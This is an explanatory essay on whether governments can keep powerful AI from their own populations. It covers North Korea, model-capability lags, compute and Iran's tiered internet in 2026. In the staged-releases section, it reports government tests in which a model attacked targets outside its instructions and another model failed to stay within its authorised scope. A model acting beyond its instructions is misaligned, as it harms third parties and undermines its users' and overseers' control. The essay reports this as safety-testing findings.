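# Can a state keep powerful AI from its own population, and who gains if it does?

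## What it means for a state to monopolise AI against its own people

A state monopolises artificial intelligence against its own people when its officials can use powerful AI systems and most of its population cannot. These systems are general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer questions, write computer code, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. In such a country, a ministry official might have a model on the office computer that will answer any question and search any archive the ministry holds, while an engineering student in the same city has a phone that reaches only domestic websites and has never used such a model.

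North Korea comes closest to such a monopoly. Park Min-ju, a professor at South Korea's National Institute for Peace, Unification and Democracy Education, thinks it highly likely that the state uses ChatGPT to train hackers and elite IT staff, while the general public cannot use it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025). Park says even the permitted users work under surveillance. This is an outside expert's inference. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) reports that a state propaganda outlet broadcast footage of researchers at Kim Il Sung University learning about ChatGPT, but such footage shows what the government wants foreigners to see. Better evidence comes from the companies that run the models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had closed suspected North Korean accounts that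 had produced fraudulent résumés and cover letters, and that operatives had also used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to pass coding tests and do the work once hired.

The evidence on the student's side is stronger. Baek (2024), in *Digital Architecture of Control*, drew on years of interviews with defectors and put the share of North Koreans with unrestricted internet access at zero. Around 7 million North Koreans own domestically branded smartphones, and about a fifth of the population uses a state Wi-Fi network, but that network connects to a national intranet. A small number of users can access the global internet for specific purposes.

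### An external lead and an internal monopoly

The phrase "a state with powerful AI" can refer to two different advantages. An external lead is a state's advantage in AI over other states. An internal monopoly is a government's possession of AI that its own population cannot use. A state can have either without the other.

The United States has an external lead but, for the most part, no internal monopoly, since its companies build the strongest models and sell access to most of them to anyone with an account. North Korea has an internal monopoly but no external lead. Its operatives used American models that South Korean or Japanese officials could also use, so Pyongyang gained a lead over the student but not over Seoul or Tokyo. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) names Estonia the freest online environment of the 38 countries that the American nonprofit Freedom House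 assessed this year. Estonia has neither advantage, because it builds no frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date) and its people can use whatever its officials can buy.

A state could monopolise AI against both other countries and its own people if its government had a model stronger than anything abroad and its people had nothing comparable. China's filtered internet is not yet an internal monopoly, because Chinese citizens use domestic chatbots in great numbers. Any monopoly there would consist of the AI that officials have beyond those chatbots.

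A government's hold over its population therefore depends on the capability lag, the time between a capability reaching the best-placed users and reaching a given other group. The quality of the government's model, taken alone, is a poor measure of that hold. Even a mediocre model gives a ministry a complete internal monopoly if nobody outside the ministry has any model, and the best model in the world gives it only a slight one if the public gets the same model a month later.

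### How a model comes to exist, and what it takes to run one

Whether a government can create and maintain such a lag depends on a few technical facts. A model begins as a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the network produces nonsense. The developer feeds in a passage of text with the next word hidden, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then calculates the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. The error is about 4.6 if that probability was 1 in 100, and about 0.1 if it was 9 in 10. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, then adjusts each weight slightly in that direction.

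The developer repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Further training rewards the model for giving useful answers and solving problems. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with this file and enough chips can run the model without the training text or the cluster of machines that produced it. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download this file.

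Compute here means chips and the electricity to run them. Training a model takes a great deal of it, and so does running the trained model each time to get an answer, which is called inference. Producing each token (a word or a fragment of a word) takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token, so an answer of 500 tokens needs about 100 trillion. If the same model works by itself for hours on a piece of software and writes a million tokens, it needs 2,000 times as much. These figures are rough, and many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers the count. But a model always needs more compute the more it is used, whereas a government can copy a book or an ordinary program for everyone at almost no expense once it exists.

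A government short of chips may therefore end up monopolising AI without banning anything. It has enough compute for a few thousand officials but not for 20 million people, and it serves the officials first. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt make a related point about Southeast Asia in a Lowy Institute article replying to Mark Zuckerberg's promise of superintelligence for everyone. Data centres and reliable electricity are unevenly spread there, and the two argue that access will depend on who controls chips, energy and infrastructure as well as on price. A shortage and a ban look much the same to a student, but they call for different remedies, and only the ban requires the government to police anyone.

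Most people who use a strong model reach it over the internet. The model runs in a company's data centre, so the user needs only a cheap phone. But the state can block the connection, and the company can read the user's questions, refuse to answer them or close the account. Trajano and Luyt add that a company that provides AI this way may strengthen its own position even as it extends what its users can do.

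People can also run a model on their own machines. Once they have the weights, by download or on a storage drive that someone else has filled, using the model sends no messages out, so there is no connection to cut or account to close. Hardware limits which models they can run. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. Compressing it to half a byte per weight reduces that to 50 gigabytes, which is still too much. A model with 8 billion weights compresses to about 4 gigabytes and fits easily, but is much less capable. New Atlas's *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* reports the same observation from 38 North, an American research group that monitors North Korea. The group suspects that the country's new state chatbot runs locally on a foreign open-weight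 model, and notes that modest PCs can run some of these models with lower-quality results, while larger models need stronger machines.

### Use, weights, and the goods and income

A government that wants to keep AI from its people can withhold the use of a model, its weights, or the goods and income it produces. Withholding one without the others is more common than one might expect.

Using a model means giving it one's own questions and tasks. Hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT but do not have its weights, so their access lasts only as long as OpenAI and their own government allow it. Having the weights gives more durable access, because no one can revoke a file on a private disk, but the file is of little use without the chips to run it. A state could in principle allow large open-weight models and control the sale of powerful computers, leaving most citizens with files they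 could not practically run.

A population can receive goods and income from AI without being able to use it. A patient benefits when her hospital uses AI to help diagnose her, even if she never uses the model herself. Park lists AI robots for medical assistance among the technologies in North Korean universities, and if those robots work, some North Koreans already benefit from AI that they cannot use themselves. On a larger scale, a government could run AI in its factories, farms and offices, forbid everyone else to use it, and distribute the proceeds as cheaper medicine, lower taxes or cash. Whether a government would share the proceeds depends on its incentives, not on the technology.

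Some North Koreans do use AI, but the state takes the income from their work. North Korea stations IT workers abroad, around 3,000 by an estimate Baek gives, who take remote jobs under false identities. They have used AI tools since 2025 and bring the government hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*.

People with no access to AI may still be subject to it every day, in ways they don't welcome. The North Korean universities on Park's list also work with facial recognition, and Baek describes a government that has steadily digitised its surveillance.

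### Five countries, two questions

Most of the evidence on how far states withhold AI from their people in practice comes from five countries. These can be grouped by whether the state, or a company on its territory, has frontier or near-frontier AI, and by whether the population has open access to the internet. Internet access matters because most people can reach a strong model only online.

Freedom House's annual *Freedom on the Net* gives a rough measure of internet freedom. It scores countries from 0 to 100 on 21 questions, and the latest edition covers June 2025 to May 2026. A score of 70 or above counts as free, 40 to 69 as partly free and anything lower as not free, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo in *ইন্টারনেট স্বাধীনতায় বাংলাদেশের উন্নতি, গণমাধ্যম নিয়ে উদ্বেগ*, which also listed scores for China, Iran and Russia.

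| State | Frontier or near-frontier AI? | Open internet for the population? | Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes: American companies build the strongest models | Yes: residents can reach nearly any site or service | 73 |
| China | Near-frontier: companies such as Alibaba publish strong models | No: the state censors domestic platforms and blocks many foreign ones | 9 |
| Russia | No: domestic models trail well behind | No: the state blocks many foreign services and orders mobile shutdowns | 16 |
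| Iran | No: no domestic developer comes close | No: only a privileged few connect freely | 9 |
| North Korea | No: the country has no large data centres | No: ordinary users reach only a national intranet | Not scored |

The scores are an imperfect proxy for the question in the grid, because Freedom House also counts what happens to people after they connect. The American score is only three points above the threshold for "free". Vesteinsson links an earlier fall to restrictions on civic space, and current examples include federal surveillance of online activists and prosecutions of online journalists. These restrictions are serious, but they do not stop an American from opening an account with an AI company. For Russia, the score and the grid agree. Russian authorities are also targeting virtual private networks (VPNs), which people commonly use to get round blocks because they disguise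 where traffic is going. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) describes intensifying blocking of VPNs and their removal from app stores.

An open connection is less common than readers in a free country may assume. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) note in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free. This year's assessment covers about 71% of the world's users, after Freedom House paused its work on 34 countries, and the remaining 29% have no rating. Among users in the countries it did assess, the share is about 13%.

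An open internet connection does not guarantee access to the best AI either. It lets people use the models developers choose to sell, but a developer or government can withhold its strongest model even in a country with no censorship. The United States therefore counts as open for internet access, though that classification does not extend to unreleased models.

The grid shows that the states with the tightest internet controls are not the ones that build the strongest models. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no models near the frontier. But China shares the lowest score in the index with Iran and Myanmar, and its developers are not far behind the Americans, which is reason to doubt that censorship alone prevents a country from building good AI. Wealth, sanctions and the supply of chips probably explain more of the difference, though five countries are too few to settle the point.

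The governments of Iran and North Korea therefore have an advantage in AI only over their own people. Their officials have a connection or an account that the population lacks, and they depend on models made by foreigners. If officials use an American model through false accounts, they lose access when the company finds the accounts. If they download an open-weight model instead, no company can take it back, but they remain at least as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model.

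## How long a lead in AI can be held

A government can more easily keep powerful AI from its population when nobody abroad offers an equally capable model. Once a foreign company sells one, or lets anyone download its weights, the government has to block access to that model as well as control its own laboratories. So how long a country can hold a lead over other countries matters to its own population as well as to its rivals.

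Holding a lead in AI requires advanced chips, electricity, researchers, model weights that stay secret, and rivals that fail to catch up on their own. No government controls all of this in 2026. The United States comes closest, mostly by regulating private companies.

### Chips, power, people and secrets

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that AI developers want most. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The American government uses its hold on this supply chain to keep the best chips out of China, but Chinese developers have rented time on chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US Department of Commerce has now tightened its rules on these rentals, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed its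 releases because it lacks chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is moving to Huawei's chips and adapting its software to them.

A rough calculation suggests that a rival with the same algorithms as the leader but a tenth of the chips is a year or less behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast AI progress would do to the world, combines two trends. The computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these multiply "effective" training compute by more than ten a year, so a tenfold shortage of chips puts the rival about where the leader was a year ago. Counting improvements that developers make after the main training run raises the rate to about 30 times a year and shortens the delay to about eight months.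 The trends run only to early 2025, and the higher rate includes an informal estimate by Anthropic.

Electricity is harder for one country to monopolise. An advanced chip draws more than a kilowatt, including cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them draw over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes use on average. Utilities and the officials who approve grid connections control this supply, and any country can increase its own. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

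Researchers who leave take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). By December 2026 Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on public sale, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Published methods spread even more easily. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and their competitors have built on it since.

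The companies that trained the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Financial Times investigation, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three of a five-level security scale from the American research organisation RAND. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attackers but not foreign intelligence services. If a foreign service stole the weights, the state would lose its lead over that country, but ordinary people anywhere might gain nothing, since the government that stole the weights would have its own reasons to keep them secret.

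A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress this way, which several of them deny. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October. Distillation requires access to the model, so the model's owner could prevent it by selling access to nobody, but would then earn nothing towards the next training run.

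### The measured lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) is a good measure of how long a lead lasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months.

Epoch's researchers combine results from many tests into one score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date. To judge significance, they resampled the test results many times and recalculated the scores. If the open model beat the older closed one in at least 5% of the samples, it counted as having caught up. That is a lenient test, and when they required the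 open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Epoch also says even this estimate may be too low, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

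In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on hacking skill alone. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones that call for over ten years' experience. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated network has no active defenders.

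The resulting range of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. The shorter gap may not last, because two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model for hacking, six to seven months behind.

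A model can look close to the frontier on one test and far from it on another. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July, beat the leading American models at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, reported that British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks that same month. An earlier CAISI evaluation put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

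| Measured by | Date (2026) | Skill and open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General; best available each day | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | May | General; DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber; GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General; Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

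Raschka's figure is the lowest partly because of how he counts. He measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had replaced it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese developers' lag could reach nine months, but it relies partly on an index that had just changed its tests in ways that lowered those developers' scores.

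A lag also matters less to users if the model they have can already do the job. On Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The lags were similar, but according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks for which companies pay Anthropic.

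### What a lag means in practice

The research organisation METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of H, which doubles every D months. The horizon halves for every D months a group is behind, so a group L months behind has models with a time horizon of H divided by 2^(L/D).

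Anthropic estimated D at around four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and AISI found 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time. With D = 4, a lag of 4 months gives a factor of 2, 12 months a factor of 8, and 24 months a factor of 64. If the leader's model can finish a 64-hour project, the model of a group 4 months behind can finish a 32-hour project. That falls to 8 hours for a group a year behind and one hour for a group two years behind.

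The answer depends heavily on the doubling time D, especially for long lags. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, so a 12-month lag gives a factor of about 17. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks, which reduces the factor to about 4. Lyptus also found that open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. That is one doubling time, so by its figures open models could handle tasks half as long.

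The same study shows that having less compute can have the same effect as having an older model. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it could use ten million tokens per task instead of two million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. A government could therefore leave its people in effect ten months behind by giving them the same model its officials use but only a fifth of the tokens per task.

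The measure becomes unreliable for the strongest models. METR gives a model tasks of known length, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and estimates the length at which the model would fail half the time. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. The test contains few long tasks because building them means paying experts to spend days on them, so a model that passes most of them leaves few failures to fit. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The formula still gives the ratio between two groups if the trend continues, but nobody can now check that ratio at the frontier.

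### Staged releases in 2026

All the public measurements leave out the time a company has a model before selling it. In 2026 the American companies deliberately lengthened that time for some of their strongest systems.

In April, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws largely by itself. Epoch AI later estimated that the model was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skill. Anthropic limited it to its own staff and a few outside customers, then extended access to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. AISI also tested it, so part of the British government saw what the model could do before the public could use it. The reasoning behind this early access is that attackers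 will eventually have similar tools and defenders need a head start. AISI makes the same point about open-weight models, since developers cannot withdraw them after release and users can remove their safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk under its own safety rules. It then released a version to paying customers that refuses advanced hacking requests, and kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The British government again had more access than the public. AISI tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its instructions by tampering with software that others rely on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra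 ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3%.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The concern was that the model might do things nobody had asked it to do, whoever was using it.

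In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the American government closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, had asked both companies to suspend this research, according to a New York Times report cited by AFP in Khaleej Times. The NSA did not immediately comment, and the companies appear to have continued. The government had the models' most sensitive results before the public knew of them, though nothing in the statement shows that it had the models themselves.

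These delays hurt defenders outside the chosen group. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Hugging Face used an open-weight GLM model from China instead.

### Whether the leader pulls away

A lead of a few months might grow if the leader began using its AI to do its research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. It argues that once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at close to the AI rate, and technology will advance faster. The first developer to reach that point would use its best models to build better ones, perhaps without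 selling them.

Even a modest difference in speed would widen a lead. Suppose a rival starts four months behind and every four months doubles the length of the tasks its AI can complete, while the leader moves 1.5 times as fast. After a year, the leader has made 18 months of progress at the rival's pace and the rival has made 12, so the gap has grown from four months to ten. The leader's AI can then complete tasks nearly 6 times as long as the rival's, up from twice as long at the start. If the leader moves three times as fast, the gap after a year is 28 months and its AI can complete tasks 128 times as long.

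OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a survey, OpenAI's researchers said that keeping these agents for three months was worth 30% of their team's compute. But success varied from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing some kinds of code, and OpenAI says people are still central to the work. OpenAI also sells agents, so it has some reason to report that they are useful.

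There are good reasons to expect the gap to stay short. Rivals can buy the same agents unless the leader stops selling them, and research needs experiments, which take chips and time however quickly a model thinks. Followers also have an easier task, because they are reproducing something they know is possible. Two competing companies reached the cryptography findings separately within months of each other, which is consistent with a short gap.

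Measurements so far suggest that AI capabilities diffuse quickly. The lag Epoch found has stayed between three and four months since 2023, and although some later estimates are longer, none shows a leader pulling out of reach. This evidence is limited because it comes from released models, so it would miss a company that pulled far ahead and kept its best system to itself. An American government that wanted a lasting internal monopoly would need a company to do this, or would have to stop diffusion by force.

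### What a government would have to ban or seize

To keep powerful AI from its population, the United States would first have to forbid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American companies to sell their strongest models, or seize the weights and data centres. Based on the measurements above, this alone would keep comparable AI from the public for less than a year, because a foreign developer would publish an equivalent by then.

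The state would then have to keep foreign models out. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and suggested that it might bar American firms from using their models, which would have been a partial ban. It wanted to protect the external lead, and the idea met resistance at once. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and by the end of that week 235 companies had signed it, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to @IT. Chinese models' share of business usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, had risen from 4.5% at the start of 2025 to 63% in early July 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably keener on cheap open models than most companies are, but an import ban would still have been expensive.

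Banning new downloads would also leave the copies already on people's disks. The government would have to outlaw possession of the files and search for them, or control the machines that run them. Large data centres are few and easy to find, but personal computers are not, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within about a year. To prevent the next generation of models, the government would also have to restrict what its researchers publish and where they work.

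If all this succeeded, the lag would grow by a month every month instead of staying fixed. People whose best model was four months old on the day of the ban would be 16 months behind after a year and 28 after two. With D = 4, the gap in task length would grow from a factor of 2 to 16 and then to 128. The United States would have to take every one of these steps because the companies that build the models are based there. A government with no frontier developer on its territory would only have to stop imports, and it could start by restricting internet access.

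## Rationing the connection: Iran's tiered internet

For 88 days in 2026 the Iranian government cut most of its people off from the global internet while officials, approved journalists and some paying professionals stayed online. This was tiered access, in which the state gives different groups different levels of internet or AI access. Nearly all the evidence from Iran concerns the internet as a whole rather than AI, but limits on internet access also limit the use of foreign AI models.

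### How one network treats two people differently

Data leaving Iran passes through a gateway, where the domestic network meets foreign ones. Each packet carries the addresses of its sender and its destination, and equipment at the gateway can check both against a list and drop any packet the rules forbid. It can also use deep packet inspection, which examines the traffic itself for signs of a particular app or a VPN. Alimardani (2026), in *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool*, traces much of this equipment to Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE.

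For years the state used a blacklist at the gateway, blocking particular sites and apps and leaving other connections abroad open. After the war began, it moved most people to a whitelist, which blocks all connections abroad except for approved routes, sites and users. Saremifar (2026), in *The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran*, describes this as a shift from controlling websites to controlling who may connect, and by what path.

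A whitelist would paralyse a country whose banks and shops depended on foreign servers, so Iran has spent years building the National Information Network, which carries banking, messaging, maps and government services domestically. These services mostly keep running when the state cuts international connections.

The operator can then exempt particular people. It knows which SIM card each connection comes from, so it can send an approved SIM's traffic through a gateway with looser rules, or give that SIM a fixed address that the filter lets through. Traffic data from 28 February, the first day of the wartime blackout, fit this kind of selective filtering. Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* reports that traffic on Iran's three main operators fell close to zero that day, but their networks kept sending the route announcements that tell foreign networks where to send data. If the state had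 disconnected the country outright, those announcements would probably have stopped too.

To exempt someone, the state also has to know who they are. Applicants for Internet Pro, the paid tier that operators began selling in February, submit their national ID number, which the operator matches to the registered owner of the SIM. They must also show a business licence, a commercial card or an economic code, and some merchants have to apply in person at the Chamber of Commerce, according to Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026). Users accept certain commitments and receive a connection tied to a specific address, which the state can monitor and trace. Saremifar reports that companies also had to sign for their employees, and that only a limited number of people in each company could have access.

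The last barrier is price, which excludes people who would otherwise qualify.

### White SIMs, 2013 to 2025

Iranian officials proposed a "legal VPN" for approved users in March 2013, according to Filterwatch's *Tiered Internet*, but could not build it at the time. Exemptions spread piecemeal instead. After the state banned Telegram in 2018, it approved unfiltered internet for 100 journalists whom the Ministry of Culture had vetted. During the shutdown of November 2019, a letter on the Communications Ministry's letterhead told government bodies to list in an Excel file the foreign sites and services they needed whitelisted.

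Phone lines exempt from filtering became known as white SIMs. Alimardani dates them to at least 2013 and says the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which sets internet policy, formalised the system in July 2025. *Iran Passes Bylaw Expanding Censorship with Tiered Internet Policy* (Shahrzad, 2025) reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had promised voters an end to filtering, was present when the council approved the regulation. The government has not published the regulation's full text.

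In November 2025 the social network X began showing the country from which an account operates. Iran blocks X, so ordinary Iranians reach it through VPNs, which make their connections appear to come from abroad. Accounts that X placed inside Iran were therefore probably using connections exempt from the block. Their owners included pro-government figures and some people the public had long regarded as opposition voices. Alimardani says people in the second group had used their access to steer online debate in the regime's favour while claiming that the regime persecuted them.

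The scandal embarrassed Pezeshkian. In early December he said he had ordered that the white lines "be turned black as well" so that their holders would learn what others endured, according to Iran International's *Iran keeps loyal voices online as public faces record internet blackout* (2026). The lines were still working three months later.

Nobody outside the state knows how many white SIMs exist. *Tiered Internet in the Islamic Republic* estimates that roughly 50,000 people have lightly filtered or unfiltered access, including officials, clerics, professors and journalists close to the regime. That is about one in 1,800 of Iran's roughly 90 million people. The estimate covers more than SIM cards. Modern Ghana's *Inside Iran’s new two-tier internet access, as blackout drags on* describes the number of people on the whitelist as unknown.

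### Two shutdowns in 2026

On 8 January the state cut the internet during nationwide protests over the collapsing currency and economy. Security forces killed thousands of people, according to Alimardani. BBC's *Iran's internet is returning* reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the government had acted in response to "terrorist operations". VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* says the shutdown lasted 20 days, while New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* says about seven. The sources probably differ on what counts as offline, since Filterwatch found a little traffic from about 18 January and a broader return around 27 January.

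Internet access returned only partially. In early February, Behzad Akbari, a deputy communications minister, wrote that the remaining restrictions were "beyond the control" of his ministry (Combs 2026, *Iran's internet slowly returns but remains heavily filtered*). Businesses complained about their losses, and the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, approved a plan to keep some businesses connected in future crises. The operator MCI began selling the resulting service, Internet Pro, on 25 February.

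Three days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the state cut off the public again. It was better prepared than in January, when the domestic network had gone down along with everything else. This time the domestic network stayed up from the start, and news agencies soon published a list of essential sites that worked on it. Newsrooms, white SIMs and some government systems kept their foreign connections from the first hours.

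On 10 March the government's spokeswoman, Fatemeh Mohajerani, said that the state would provide opportunities to people who "can carry our voice further". Five days later, in a Zoom interview with the American network CBS, Araghchi was asked why he was online when millions of Iranians were not. He said it was because he was their voice. Alimardani sees these remarks as an open trade of connectivity for propaganda. They also fit poorly with the security argument, since a foreign minister or an influencer with an open connection is no safer from hackers than a translator or a shopkeeper.

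### The price of Internet Pro and of the black market

Filterwatch reported that Internet Pro was at first limited to 500 users, with a special SIM priced at about 2.2 million tomans. Other operators later received permission to sell similar packages, and by mid-April businesses across the country could apply, according to The Star's *Iran offers limited Internet in rare move to stem war losses* (2026).

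By May, a one-year package of 50 gigabytes cost about 2 million tomans plus 2.8 million for activation, according to Lister and Karimi's CNN report, *Iran’s two-tier internet access fuels anger and exposes cracks in the regime*. The average monthly wage was between 20 and 35 million tomans, so the package and activation together cost 14 to 24% of a month's pay. Tehran Bureau reported a limit of 5 gigabytes a day. Dollar prices are less reliable. The package alone cost about $24 at CNN's exchange rate, but a tech worker told AFP that he had paid around $11 for 50 gigabytes, according to Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*.

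People without a privileged line turned to the black market. Payande (2026), in *The price of access*, interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users in Iran during and just after the fighting. Before the war, most of them could get a VPN for less than $2 a month. VPN prices then rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, but prices rose more sharply for "configurations", custom connection profiles that reached the open internet by other routes. Sellers charged 400,000 to 700,000 tomans per gigabyte for these, compared with about 10,000 for getting round the filter before the war.

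| Connection, spring 2026 | Tomans per gigabyte | Multiple of the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mobile data, mostly domestic sites | 8,000 | 1 |
| Internet Pro, each extra gigabyte | 40,000 | 5 |
| Internet Pro, first 50 gigabytes with activation | 96,000 | 12 |
| Black-market configuration | 400,000 to 700,000 | 50 to 88 |

Ten interviews cannot establish an average price, but other reports give prices of the same order. A Tehran resident told CNN that a couple of gigabytes cost 500,000 to a million tomans, and Euronews' *Tehran's tiered internet leaves most Iranians in the dark 82 days on* (2026) found ordinary people paying up to 12 times as much as Internet Pro users. A family with a white SIM or a business licence paid a small fraction of what its neighbours paid for the same gigabyte, and people with neither privileged access nor influential contacts paid the most.

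### Who got in, who did not, and who sold it on

Being in an eligible profession did not guarantee access. Behrooz Mahmoodi-Bakhtiari, a linguistics professor at the University of Tehran, told AFP that colleagues had been invited to subscribe but he had not. He could rely on the internet only on campus and called himself a "third-class citizen" off campus. Saremifar found three categories of access for the press. One apparently had no filtering, another included WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram, X and YouTube, and the third seemed to lack WhatsApp. Some journalists lost their white access during the war. The operator Irancell said it had no role in deciding who got which kind of access.

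Accounts of the academic tier conflict. Saremifar lists YouTube among the services it opened, but RBC-Ukraine reports that professors could see only scientific databases, while doctors had access mostly to WhatsApp. Access may have varied by operator and month as well as by profession. Saremifar also found that the state had opened three tunnelling protocols for companies. These connect an office to a server abroad, so a firm can reach its foreign suppliers and software without the state having to unblock each site.

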